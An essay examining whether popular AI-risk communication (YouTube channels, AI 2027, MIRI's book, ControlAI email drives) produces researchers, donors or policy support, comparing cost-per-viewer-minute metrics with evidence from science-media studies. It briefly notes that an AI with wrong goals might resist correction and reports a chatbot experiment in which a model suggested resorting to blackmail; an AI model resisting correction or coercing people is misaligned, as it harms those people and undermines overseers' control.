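# Does popular communication about AI risk produce researchers, donors or policy support?

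## What is public outreach about AI risk meant to achieve?

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People concerned about it mostly worry about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what goals a trained system will pursue once it is powerful enough to act on them. A system with the wrong goals and more ability than its makers might resist correction. AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent such a catastrophe.

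Experts disagree about how seriously to take the danger. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity, and think the forecasts overrate existing technology.

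According to the Inquirer, wealthy AI safety donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that money built a supply of staff for laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was still partly aimed at insiders. In it, the organisers explain that people found the most severe risks hard to raise in public, and that they wanted worried experts to know how many others shared their concern. Much of the newer outreach is aimed at the general public.

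### The projects and their backers

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube since the mid-2010s. In his application for a $39,000 grant, included in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, he described his audience as "intelligent and technically-minded young people". He wanted them to learn that AI safety is real research with hard unsolved problems, and that the field is hiring. He also hoped to give researchers explanations they could pass on, and to become a researcher himself. The fund's reviewer liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than reach the largest possible audience. Marcus Abramovitch, who compared the costs of several channels in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), puts the fund's support for Miles at about $300,000 over three years.

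Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated explainers, told Abramovitch it had received far more, about $4.4 million in grants. Much of that came from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its first two grants to the channel, totalling $285,000, came under a programme for "growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for a further $1 million in 2023. Both funders were therefore paying for field-building, which is organised work to bring people into AI safety.

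The AI Futures Project wrote for a different audience. This small nonprofit, directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The AI Futures Project (2025) complained in its appeal for funds that many people in influential positions were barely paying attention. By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, and $3.05 million from private donors. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same article introduced a sequel, AI 2040, which proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

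80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, launched the YouTube channel AI in Context in July 2025 with a video about AI 2027. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it lists career changes first among the channel's aims, followed by raising the status of ideas about AI risk and getting people to act.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is part of a campaign for a worldwide halt. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did technical research for two decades before it turned to public warning. MIRI (2024) set out the plan before the book came out. MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their staff, then the advisers they consult, especially those with a background in national security. It also wants to reach the public, because "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that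 regulation becomes". Technical people are a fourth audience, partly because MIRI wants competent critics to challenge its arguments. The tone is deliberately blunt. When the Center for AI Safety announced its *Statement on AI Extinction*, it said it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that count as respectable, whereas MIRI says it would rather shatter the window.

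The book has cost MIRI more than it has earned. Donors and foundations fund the organisation, and MIRI (2025) budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach in 2026, out of a total budget of about $8 million.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a commercial film by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Focus Features lists its release date as March 27, 2026. Ted Tremper, one of its producers, told Newsday that the film assumes "zero knowledge of the subject matter". Tristan Harris, who appears in it, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that the race between companies and countries changes once the fear of everybody losing outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. For viewers who want to do something, the center's web page about the film offers a discussion guide, seven policy principles and a movement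 to join. Campaigners call such a specific request to the audience a call to action.

The Frame Fellowship trains people who make videos about AI risk. Its first cohort of 11 spent eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026. The Inquirer reports that 60% of what they produced had to concern AI's effects on society. Manifund, a funding platform, presents the programme together with the groups Mox and Explainable. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an essay by the fellowship's founder, describes the goal as finding the next Robert Miles and the next AI 2027. A second cohort of 14 began in September 2026. Several of its members work inside AI safety organisations, and the Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists one who is widening the applicant pool of MATS, a research training programme. Other groups pay creators directly. The Future of Life Institute has funded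 30 projects, and the British group ControlAI sponsors established science channels.

### From exposure to effect

The people behind this outreach hope it will produce new researchers, donations and support for policy. None of them states that donations are the main purpose, though MIRI, the AI Futures Project and the Center for Humane Technology all ask the public for money. Each outcome requires a series of steps, starting with someone encountering the material.

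| Step | Researcher | Donor | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A computer science student comes across a video | A company founder hears a podcast | A voter sees a clip |
| Attention | Watches it through | Listens and reads further | Stops scrolling |
| Belief | The problem is real and unsolved | Money would reduce the danger | Government should restrict AI |
| Intention | Plans to apply for a course | Plans to give | Plans to write to a legislator |
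| Action | Trains and takes a job | Sends the money | Writes, or votes on the issue |
| Effect | Does work that makes AI safer | Pays for work that would not otherwise happen | Helps to pass a law that reduces the danger |

The share of people who get from exposure to effect is the product of the shares who get across each link:

P(effect) = P(attention) × P(belief) × P(intention) × P(action) × P(effect given action)

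Each term counts only people who completed the step before it. Suppose one person in ten completes each step. A million viewers then yield 100,000 who pay attention, 10,000 who believe, 1,000 who intend to act, 100 who act and 10 whose action makes a difference. The conversion rate, the share of people reached who take the action, is one in 10,000. If nobody completes one of the steps, a second million viewers adds nothing. This example is simplified, since a convinced viewer may convince friends, and a politician may respond to press coverage before any voter has changed their mind. The shares also tend to fall as an audience grows, because the most interested people usually arrive first.

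Outreach can easily fail at each step from attention to belief to action. Attention does not guarantee belief, even among presenters. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans toward finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". People who do believe the warning may not plan to act on it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships, so a voter can accept the warning and still vote on other issues.

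People who intend to act often do not, because there are few positions available. Visitors to the 80,000 Hours job board, which covers other causes as well as AI, clicked on vacancies about 960,000 times in 2024. The organisation knows of 142 people who got an opportunity they found there, and thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. One person may click many times, but the drop from clicks to opportunities obtained is still steep.

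The hardest effect to observe is whether the people and support gained through outreach reduce the danger. A new recruit may go to work for an AI company, and people who share the same fears disagree about whether that reduces the danger or helps the company build faster. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with the companies. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book affected their thinking, but MIRI says it remains to be seen how much of this will turn into action. MIRI wants an international halt and expects the usual bargaining to produce ineffective compromises, so a safety-testing law would be a failure by its principles, even though it would meet the Center for Humane Technology's.

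The chains also depend on different people. A few hundred specialists would add a lot to AI safety research, but most people in a mass audience have neither the training nor the wish to join them. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsoring YouTubers. The results generally met its expectations, but an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut the spending.

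Donations depend on even fewer people. The AI Futures Project names one fund and one major individual donor as its main sources of money. It would need about 30,000 gifts of $100 to replace the $3.05 million it raised privately in 2025.

Large audiences matter for policy support because elected officials count votes, although one well-placed reader such as Vance can influence policy without them. Content that attracts millions of people may do little to produce researchers or donors. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in the research paper, and then it became a hit. The change makes sense for someone who needs voters, but the view count doesn't show whether it brought in any future researchers.

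### Telling cause from coincidence

A campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a student who watched a video would have joined the field anyway, the video had no effect on that career. 80,000 Hours applies this standard when employers ask it for lists of suitable candidates, so it doesn't count hires that the employer would have made without the list. It has done 491 of these searches since 2023 and knows of 24 placements on which its search had some counterfactual effect.

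Researchers can't observe how the same person would act both with and without seeing a video, so they use random assignment. Suppose they take 2,000 people and toss a coin for each, showing a video about AI risk to about half and a cooking video to the rest, who form the control group. The coin toss makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior interest in AI. If 12% of the first group and 9% of the control group later sign a petition, the best estimate is that the AI risk video raised signing by three percentage points. That is also an increase of a third, which sounds much bigger. With groups of this size, chance alone could move the difference by almost three points either way, so the result would still be uncertain.

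Without random assignment, self-selection makes it hard to measure the effect of outreach. People who choose to watch a half-hour video about AI are more likely than others to care about AI already, so a survey that found viewers more worried than non-viewers would show little about the video's effect. The Frame Fellowship raises the same difficulty. Many fellows multiplied their audiences during the programme, some of them twelvefold, but they had chosen to apply, and the organisers had selected 11 from more than 150 applicants. Creators that promising might have grown quickly without the fellowship.

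The most common evidence in this field is people's own accounts of what influenced them. Two people told the AI Futures Project that its tabletop exercise, a role-played simulation of an AI crisis, caused them to shift careers, and three told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. They are probably sincere, but they are guessing what they would have done otherwise, and a vivid video is easier to remember than a year of conversations with friends. Several organisations can also count the same career as a success, each claiming full credit.

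In an essay, the founder of the Frame Fellowship credits AI 2027 with their decision to turn down a six-figure consulting job and move to the Bay Area. The essay also mentions experience running one of the largest AI safety conferences in Los Angeles. If the conference came first, the founder was already involved in AI safety, and AI 2027 may have affected the timing of the move more than the choice of career. Accounts like these can show that people can enter the field this way, but not how many did so because of a particular work. They also leave out everyone who saw the same work and did nothing differently.

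## Do views and watch time measure what matters?

YouTube shows creators how many views and watch hours each video gets, but creators have no such count of viewers who later changed jobs, gave money or wrote to a legislator. Some people who make and fund videos about AI risk judge projects by the cost of attention. Views, watch hours, subscribers and copies sold are reach metrics, meaning counts of exposure. A reach metric would be enough for a funder if every thousand hours of viewing produced about the same number of researchers, donations or letters, but it would mislead if a thousand hours of one video produced fifty letters and a thousand hours of another produced none.

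### The viewer-minute formula

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin Chen, of Manifund, published what Abramovitch believes is the first public attempt to compare AI safety videos by cost-effectiveness. Their post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, takes its name from GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good each does per dollar. They wanted a common unit that would let donors compare one AI safety organisation with another, and they started with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

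quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Multiplying a video's views by its length and the share watched gives its total watch time. Abramovitch used creators' actual figures when they sent them. Otherwise, he used a script to collect views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three numbers are his own judgments, and he encouraged readers to replace them with theirs.

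Audience quality is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world. It is higher for viewers who have more influence or money, or who are at a point in their careers where they could change direction. Abramovitch expects values between 0.1 and 100, mostly between 1 and 10, though he would assign up to a billion to an audience of only the US president.

Fidelity covers how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. Someone who thinks one minute of Miles is worth four minutes of another video would give the other video 0.25. Scores normally range from 0.01 to 10.

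Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to change careers and values a call to pause AI half as much would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would score −1, so each minute watched would count as negative.

Suppose a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of about 333,000 viewer minutes. If it scores 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, those minutes are multiplied by 2, giving 667,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $3,000, that is about 220 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch counted creators' time as a cost, at a market salary, even when they had worked unpaid, and subtracted what they earned from advertising and sponsors.

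Good channels got about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch compared this with two other ways to buy people's attention. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans. That is 60 million minutes, or roughly 8 per dollar, which he tripled to 24 because Americans have more money and influence than the world average. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

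On these figures, attention from a good channel costs between a twelfth and a sixth as much as attention from a Super Bowl advertisement. Including the cost of making the advertisement would widen the gap. But anyone with $8 million can buy another Super Bowl slot and expect a similar audience, whereas the channels' scores are averages over past videos, including a few hits. Another $100,000 might not produce another hit. Abramovitch acknowledges that he measured average cost, when a donor needs to know the cost of an additional minute of watch time.

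Others have used figures like these to justify spending. When Mox, one of the groups behind the Frame Fellowship, proposed a paid fellowship for video creators, it cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar and called this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

### How much the inputs drive the answer

The product of audience quality and fidelity can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000 within the ranges that Abramovitch considers normal, so one person could value the same hour of viewing a million times more than another. His own scores were much closer together but still differed enough to matter. He gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4, and he gave only Miles more than about 0.5 for fidelity.

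The 12 came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all of them at Mox or at a social event in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and every one of them named Miles first. He took this as a sign that Miles has a valuable audience. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos as The Inside View, suggested in the comments that people near the field naturally think of Miles because he was practically the only AI safety YouTuber for about eight years. Using the poll also makes the measure partly circular. The score was meant to show which videos are worth funding to reach people near the field, but it gives Miles's minutes more weight because those people remember him.

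Even the estimates of cost and watch time changed a lot. Abramovitch first estimated that Trazzi's TikTok clips cost $24,000 and produced 18 viewer minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that the watch time was about ten times higher, and that he had used only four weeks of a $2,000-a-week grant, or $8,000. His figures gave 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but not the cost, because Trazzi had worked unpaid before the grant and everyone else's unpaid time had been counted as a cost. Trazzi then recalculated for the whole period, using $26,000 and 4.15 million minutes, and got 160 minutes per dollar.

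One TikTok account had therefore scored 18, 160 and 389 before any adjustment for quality. Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed about quality by another factor of ten. Abramovitch rated the clips 0.1 overall, while Trazzi rated them 1. Trazzi had started at 2 but lowered his rating after another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok could get a message across so well.

Miles also disputed his figures. Abramovitch had assumed that he cost $100,000 a year for ten years, but Miles said his grants came to only about $300,000. The estimate also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which had an estimated 97 million viewer minutes against 46 million on his own channel. Miles concluded that his real score was 12 to 15 times higher. Chen answered that the $1 million included income Miles had given up, so part of the gap is a disagreement about what counts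 as a cost. If scores can change this much when a creator checks the data, the ranking isn't precise enough for fine distinctions between channels, though it may still separate a very cheap channel from a very expensive one.

Commenters also questioned whether minutes are the right measure. Under the formula, one person watching for an hour counts the same as sixty similar people watching for a minute each. Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and then by a score combining views and minutes. A channel that is average on both scores 1.

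| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The Inside View (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species (Drew Spartz) | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

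Trazzi's clips are far ahead on views but fifth on the combined score. Miles is in the bottom half of both lists, although people in the field credit him more often than any other creator. The Future of Life Institute's ranking is doubtful, because Abramovitch's script counted 17 million views for the institute's whole channel, while Trazzi found only about a million for the podcast.

Abramovitch defended watch time as a measure by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video less than a minute long. He said he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. In total minutes, 3.3 million people watching for an hour would equal 100 million watching for two minutes, so his preference implies that later minutes are worth somewhat less, though not drastically less.

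Spartz pointed to advertising prices as independent evidence. Advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view than for a view of a longer video, and he thinks this is because short-form creators can rarely get viewers to do anything. That supports Abramovitch's low opinion of short clips, but it is evidence about selling products. Someone might still learn about AI risk from a clip and later look for something longer.

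### Counting actions instead of minutes

One commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bednets a health charity distributes. Donors to such a charity want to prevent malaria, and the number of nets is useful only if they know how many cases each net prevents. Abramovitch largely accepted the point, writing that donors are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that viewer minutes are an imperfect proxy for these.

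Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting the actions themselves. His formula drops length and watch time and adds a conversion rate:

quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message × successful calls to action per view

Trazzi's main example is Siliconversations, a relatively unknown YouTube channel that was missing from Abramovitch's ranking. On May 30, 2025, it released a video showing how to email a representative about AI risk in 17 seconds, using a tool from ControlAI. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about 2.5 per hundred views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views. From talking to both groups, Trazzi believes that the Rational Animations video led to many fewer emails.

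At the Siliconversations rate of emails per view, the Rational Animations video would have produced 35,000 emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15%. On this measure, the Rational Animations video did worse both in total and per view despite having 18 times the views, so a funder choosing by views would have picked the wrong video.

Trazzi thinks the difference comes from how the creators asked. Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to send the email, while most creators talk about AI risk in general and put a link underneath. His explanation is plausible, but the audiences probably differed too. Siliconversations advertised a 17-second trick that could stop AI from killing the viewer in the video's title, so the people who clicked may have been readier to act than those who chose an animated explainer. Asking the Rational Animations audience just as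 insistently might have raised its rate without bringing it near 2.5%.

There were also fewer senders than emails. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists more than 160,000 messages to US and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. If Siliconversations viewers sent emails at the same rate, the 2,000 came from about 375 people, or one for every 213 views. ControlAI later counted more than 195,000 messages. The impact report also lists 14 videos with creators who have over 20 million subscribers between them, but it doesn't break down the messages by video, so readers can't use it to check Trazzi's comparison.

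The number of emails sent is also an indirect measure of policy support. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) estimates that these persuaded about 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who have signed the group's statement, which would be one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate comes from allies of ControlAI, who declare the conflict of interest.

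Votes may be harder to win than emails. Michigan Public (2026) reported on two candidates with very large online reach who lost in California that year. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor, paid political influencers, some with millions of followers. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, repeatedly went viral and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, which averages nearly 12 million listeners a month. Their losses show that a candidate can get this much attention and still fall well short of the votes he needs, though either man might have done worse without it.

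Counting actions has a bias too, towards things people can do immediately. Someone can email a representative while watching a video, but Abramovitch estimates that a career change takes one to three years of engagement. 80,000 Hours (2023) found that people take about two years on average to change their career plans after first hearing of the organisation. If one video prompted emails and another led people to become researchers, a funder comparing them after three months would see only the first video's results.

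Trazzi called his own formula "a bit short-sighted" for this reason. He thinks people need repeated exposure before they fully understand the arguments, and cites himself as an example. He first heard about AI 2027 in a podcast interview, then read the scenario, then watched Spartz's video about it and then the one by 80,000 Hours, and understood more each time. If someone like him applied for a course after the last of these, all the credit would go to the last video under a tracking link. Counting viewer minutes would spread the credit over all of them, but would credit videos just as much when the people watching took no action.

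Repeated exposure also means that adding up the channels' audiences overstates how many people they reach. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so five videos with 100,000 views each may have reached far fewer than 500,000 people. He suggests comparing channels only with others that serve the same purpose, such as introducing the subject, prompting an action or informing people already in the field. He would also give extra weight to original work and to whatever the field most lacks. Those adjustments are reasonable, but they add two more subjective estimates.

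Small audiences sometimes donate a lot. Doom Debates, which came last in both of Dickens's rankings, reports in *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* that its viewers have donated more than $250,000, nearly all the funding it has ever received.

### What an hour of AI in Context is worth

AI in Context has published unusually full accounts of its videos' costs and audiences. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported in December that the channel's first long video, about AI 2027, cost about $160,000 in total, including about $50,000 in direct costs and about 450 hours of staff time. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of about $0.11 per hour watched. A second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, cost about $174,000 and got 2.7 million views and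 419,000 hours of watch time, or about $0.40 per hour.

These prices depend partly on earlier spending. 80,000 Hours announced the AI 2027 video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, many of whom it had gained through paid marketing. The $160,000 doesn't include the cost of building that list. Newsletter readers can account for only a small part of the 8.9 million views, but their early clicks may have helped the video spread.

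The bigger uncertainty is how much an hour of viewing is worth. 80,000 Hours compares it with an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply, but more of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. It thinks an hour of video could reasonably be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading, which changes the price as follows.

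| Value of a video hour, in reading hours | 1.4 million video hours equal | Cost per equivalent reading hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 million reading hours | $0.11 |
| 1/3 | 467,000 | $0.34 |
| 1/30 | 47,000 | $3.40 |
| 1/300 | 4,700 | $34 |

People spent about 157,000 hours reading the 80,000 Hours website in 2024. The video was therefore worth either about three years or about eleven days of the website's readership.

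The organisation's overall costs give another rough comparison. 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and counted 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, or about $18 an hour. That overstates the cost of an hour of content, because the spending includes career advising and the job board but the hours don't. About two-thirds of the hours were podcast listening. If the average hour is still as valuable as an hour of reading, the video cost between a fiftieth as much and twice as much for the same value. The costs are equal if a video hour is worth about 1/160 of the average hour. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at 1/300 the video was towards the cheaper end of the programmes it considers worthwhile.

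The AI 2027 video has since passed 10 million views, according to 80,000 Hours. This slightly lowers the cost per hour watched but doesn't narrow the range of what that hour might be worth. To narrow it, the team would need to know who is watching and what they do afterwards, and in December 2025 it had no good data on either. A commenter from a group that evaluates animal charities asked what the team was evaluating for. The question is relevant to her field because animal advocates have made many documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, replied that the team had not yet worked out an end metric and so didn't know how much impact it was having. The team also wanted viewers to act on AI risk but was unsure what to ask them to do.

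### Buying reach

80,000 Hours has also provided the most direct test of whether mass reach attracts the right people, because it paid for that reach. Its marketing spending rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. The 2022 total included $1.04 million for free books for people who joined its newsletter, $910,000 for sponsoring content creators and $338,000 for digital advertisements. Most of the advertisements targeted students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities. New newsletter subscriptions rose from 30,000 to 167,000.

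Outreach appealed to 80,000 Hours (2023) partly because it could tell fairly quickly whether the work was bringing in new subscribers, and change course if it wasn't. It couldn't tell how many of them would change careers, because career changes lagged by two years, but its best guess was that the money was well spent. Eighteen months after a small run of social media advertisements in 2017, 70 people who had discovered the organisation through them said it had changed their career plans. At least one had moved into a career that 80,000 Hours was especially excited about.

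But by almost every measure the organisation had, people who found it through its marketing were significantly less inclined to follow its advice than those who found it in other ways. The organisation expected this and thought enough promising people were arriving to justify the spending.

80,000 Hours spent a further $4.8 million on advertisements and sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people over that period, and its newsletter grew from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. The reach metrics all looked good, but after its analysis of the advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 gave disappointing results, 80,000 Hours cut marketing spending from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year. It shifted towards unpaid promotion through its own content, prioritising video.

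A bigger audience can also fail to increase the number of people an organisation advises. Applications for career advice from 80,000 Hours rose by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, from 5,663 to 9,444, but the number of advising calls fell slightly, from 1,423 to 1,317. 80,000 Hours says a shortage of staff is the main limit on the service's growth, and it has also raised its standard for accepting applicants. Having more applicants may have allowed it to choose better ones.

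The reversal is evidence against judging outreach by reach alone, but it doesn't show that the advertisements failed to recruit anyone. The review gives no cost per promising user, and most people who first saw an advertisement in late 2024 and would go on to change careers would not have done so by spring 2025. For most of the period, the organisation promoted career advice on a range of problems, and it did not narrow its focus to advanced AI until early 2025.

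Paid advertising may also be a poor guide to videos that people choose to watch. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post doubted that advertisements could reach equally good people, since people who see an advertisement haven't chosen the video and might have very little interest in it. Someone who watches AI in Context for ten minutes has shown at least some interest in AI. 80,000 Hours hasn't published a comparison of how many promising people each method brings in.

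## Does science media change what people study or work on?

Researchers outside AI have had better data on this question than makers of AI risk videos have, because schools and universities record who took which course. A researcher can use these records to compare the course choices of people who saw a film or heard a talk with those of similar people who didn't.

Some studies measure interest (what people say they would like to do), and others measure enrolment (who signs up for a course or degree). Very few measure careers (who is still working in the field years later). Someone can be interested and never enrol, or enrol and then leave, so evidence of interest doesn't establish that anyone's career changed.

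*Can Media Influence People's Career Choices?*, a 2025 systematic review by Goodwin, Finn and colleagues, found some evidence that films, television and video games affect career choice, but the research covered only a narrow range of careers. The evidence is weakest for some of the best-known examples.

### Scully, CSI and Top Gun

Dana Scully is the sceptical doctor and FBI agent in The X-Files, a television series that began in 1993. Many people credit her with drawing women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The main evidence is the Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2024), which reports an online survey of 2,021 American women in February 2018. The institute ran the survey with 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series. Among women who had seen at least eight episodes, 24% had worked in a STEM field, against 16% of those who had seen fewer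 or none. Half of the women who knew the character said she had increased their interest in STEM. The institute concluded that Scully had influenced a generation of young women to pursue STEM careers.

Girls who already liked science had more reason to watch a programme with a scientist in it. *Media and Occupational Aspirations*, which analysed two rounds of a survey of adolescents, found that the careers they hoped for in the first round strongly predicted which related programmes they watched by the second. Such self-selection could produce the gap between 24% and 16% even if Scully influenced nobody.

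The women's ages are also a problem. About 71% were 40 or older, and a woman of 45 was about 20 when the series began. Many had probably chosen what to study before they had heard of Scully. The institute grouped the women by how many episodes they had seen, regardless of when, so a chemist who started watching at 30 counts as evidence for the effect. Asking women directly doesn't solve this. In the survey, 63% of women working in STEM called Scully their role model, but they were answering questions about her up to 25 years after watching the show.

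Retelling has made the effect sound larger. The institute reported that 40% of women who watched regularly had considered working in STEM, compared with 28% of other women, which made regular viewers 43% more likely to have considered it. The Science Museum in London misreported this in a blog post as 43% of women considering a STEM career after watching.

The usual evidence that CSI and Top Gun influenced people's career choices is that applications rose after they came out. CSI, a crime drama about forensic investigators, began in 2000, and forensic science courses grew afterwards. Over the same period, universities were opening new courses and DNA testing was creating more work for crime laboratories. Some universities may have opened courses because of the series, which would count as an effect, but the enrolment figures can't separate this from growth that would have happened anyway.

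Top Gun, a 1986 film about navy fighter pilots, supposedly led many young men to visit recruiting offices. A rise in enquiries would be evidence of greater interest. Enlistment is harder to interpret because the US Navy sets a recruiting target each year and was expanding in the 1980s. Enlistment could rise because the target rose, or stay the same despite greater interest if the navy was already filling its places.

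### Television ratings and news coverage

Economists have looked for changes in media coverage that individual students didn't choose. *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice* (Choi, Lou and Mukherjee, 2018) compares the number of law school applicants each year with the ratings, three to seven years earlier, of Law & Order, a long-running American legal drama. When ratings had been one standard deviation higher, a typical swing from their average, 7.5% more people took the law school entrance test. Three years later, the number of law graduates was 4.6% higher.

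The viewing came years before the test, so applicants preparing for law school can't explain the higher ratings. But something else, such as a run of famous trials, could have made both the programme and the profession more popular. A single series also has only one audience figure a year, so there are few observations for separating its influence from the economy's. The result fits the idea that television attracts people to a profession, but it is much less certain than an experimental result would be.

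The same economists measured whether a few companies in each industry were getting far more favourable news coverage than the rest, as Facebook did when students hoped to become the next Mark Zuckerberg. An increase of one standard deviation in this imbalance was followed by about 7% more graduates with related science and engineering degrees. Starting pay in those industries later fell and the number of entry-level jobs didn't grow, which suggests that the famous companies had attracted more students than the industry needed, rather than that students were responding sensibly to better job prospects. The attraction could also reverse. Industries whose share prices jumped in the technology boom of the 1990s drew 12% more graduates into related degrees for each standard deviation in the size of the jump, and about 6% fewer after the crash.

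Before reunification, West German television signals reached only some regions of East Germany, so geography determined who could watch. Bodur (2025), in *Effect of Media on Aspirations*, compared people who grew up with and without it. Western television during childhood and adolescence raised the incomes that men aspired to. This is fairly good evidence that media can change ambitions, but it concerns years of viewing and doesn't show which careers the men chose.

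### Experiments with a film and with visiting speakers

The best evidence about a single film comes from Uganda. For *Role models in movies*, Riley (2021) took 1,500 secondary school pupils to a cinema in Kampala in October 2016. As each pupil arrived, an assistant drew a ticket from a bag, either for *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion, or for a fantasy film with no educational content. The second film was necessary because most of the pupils had rarely or never been to a cinema, and the outing alone might have motivated them.

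The younger pupils took national exams about a week later. In the group that saw the fantasy film, 27% failed maths, and Queen of Katwe cut the failure rate by 11 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on their English results or overall scores. More of them also stayed in school, as the share who took the final school exam two years later rose by six points from 27%, and by about 11 points among girls. Among the older pupils, university admissions rose by six points from 30%. The six-point increases are less certain than the maths result, since chance alone could produce differences that large up to one time in ten.

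Pupils who stayed on were no more likely to choose maths, though the film is about a girl who excels at a mathematical game. Only 221 of the younger pupils reached the final exam, so Riley could have missed a modest effect. On this evidence, the film did more to keep pupils in school than to change which subjects they chose.

Women scientists visited classrooms and talked about their work for an hour. Breda, Grenet and colleagues randomly chose half of the participating classes in 98 high schools around Paris to receive a visit (*How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, 2023). The experiment covered 19,451 pupils and 56 visitors. The L'Oréal Foundation, the cosmetics company's charity, ran the visits and helped fund the research.

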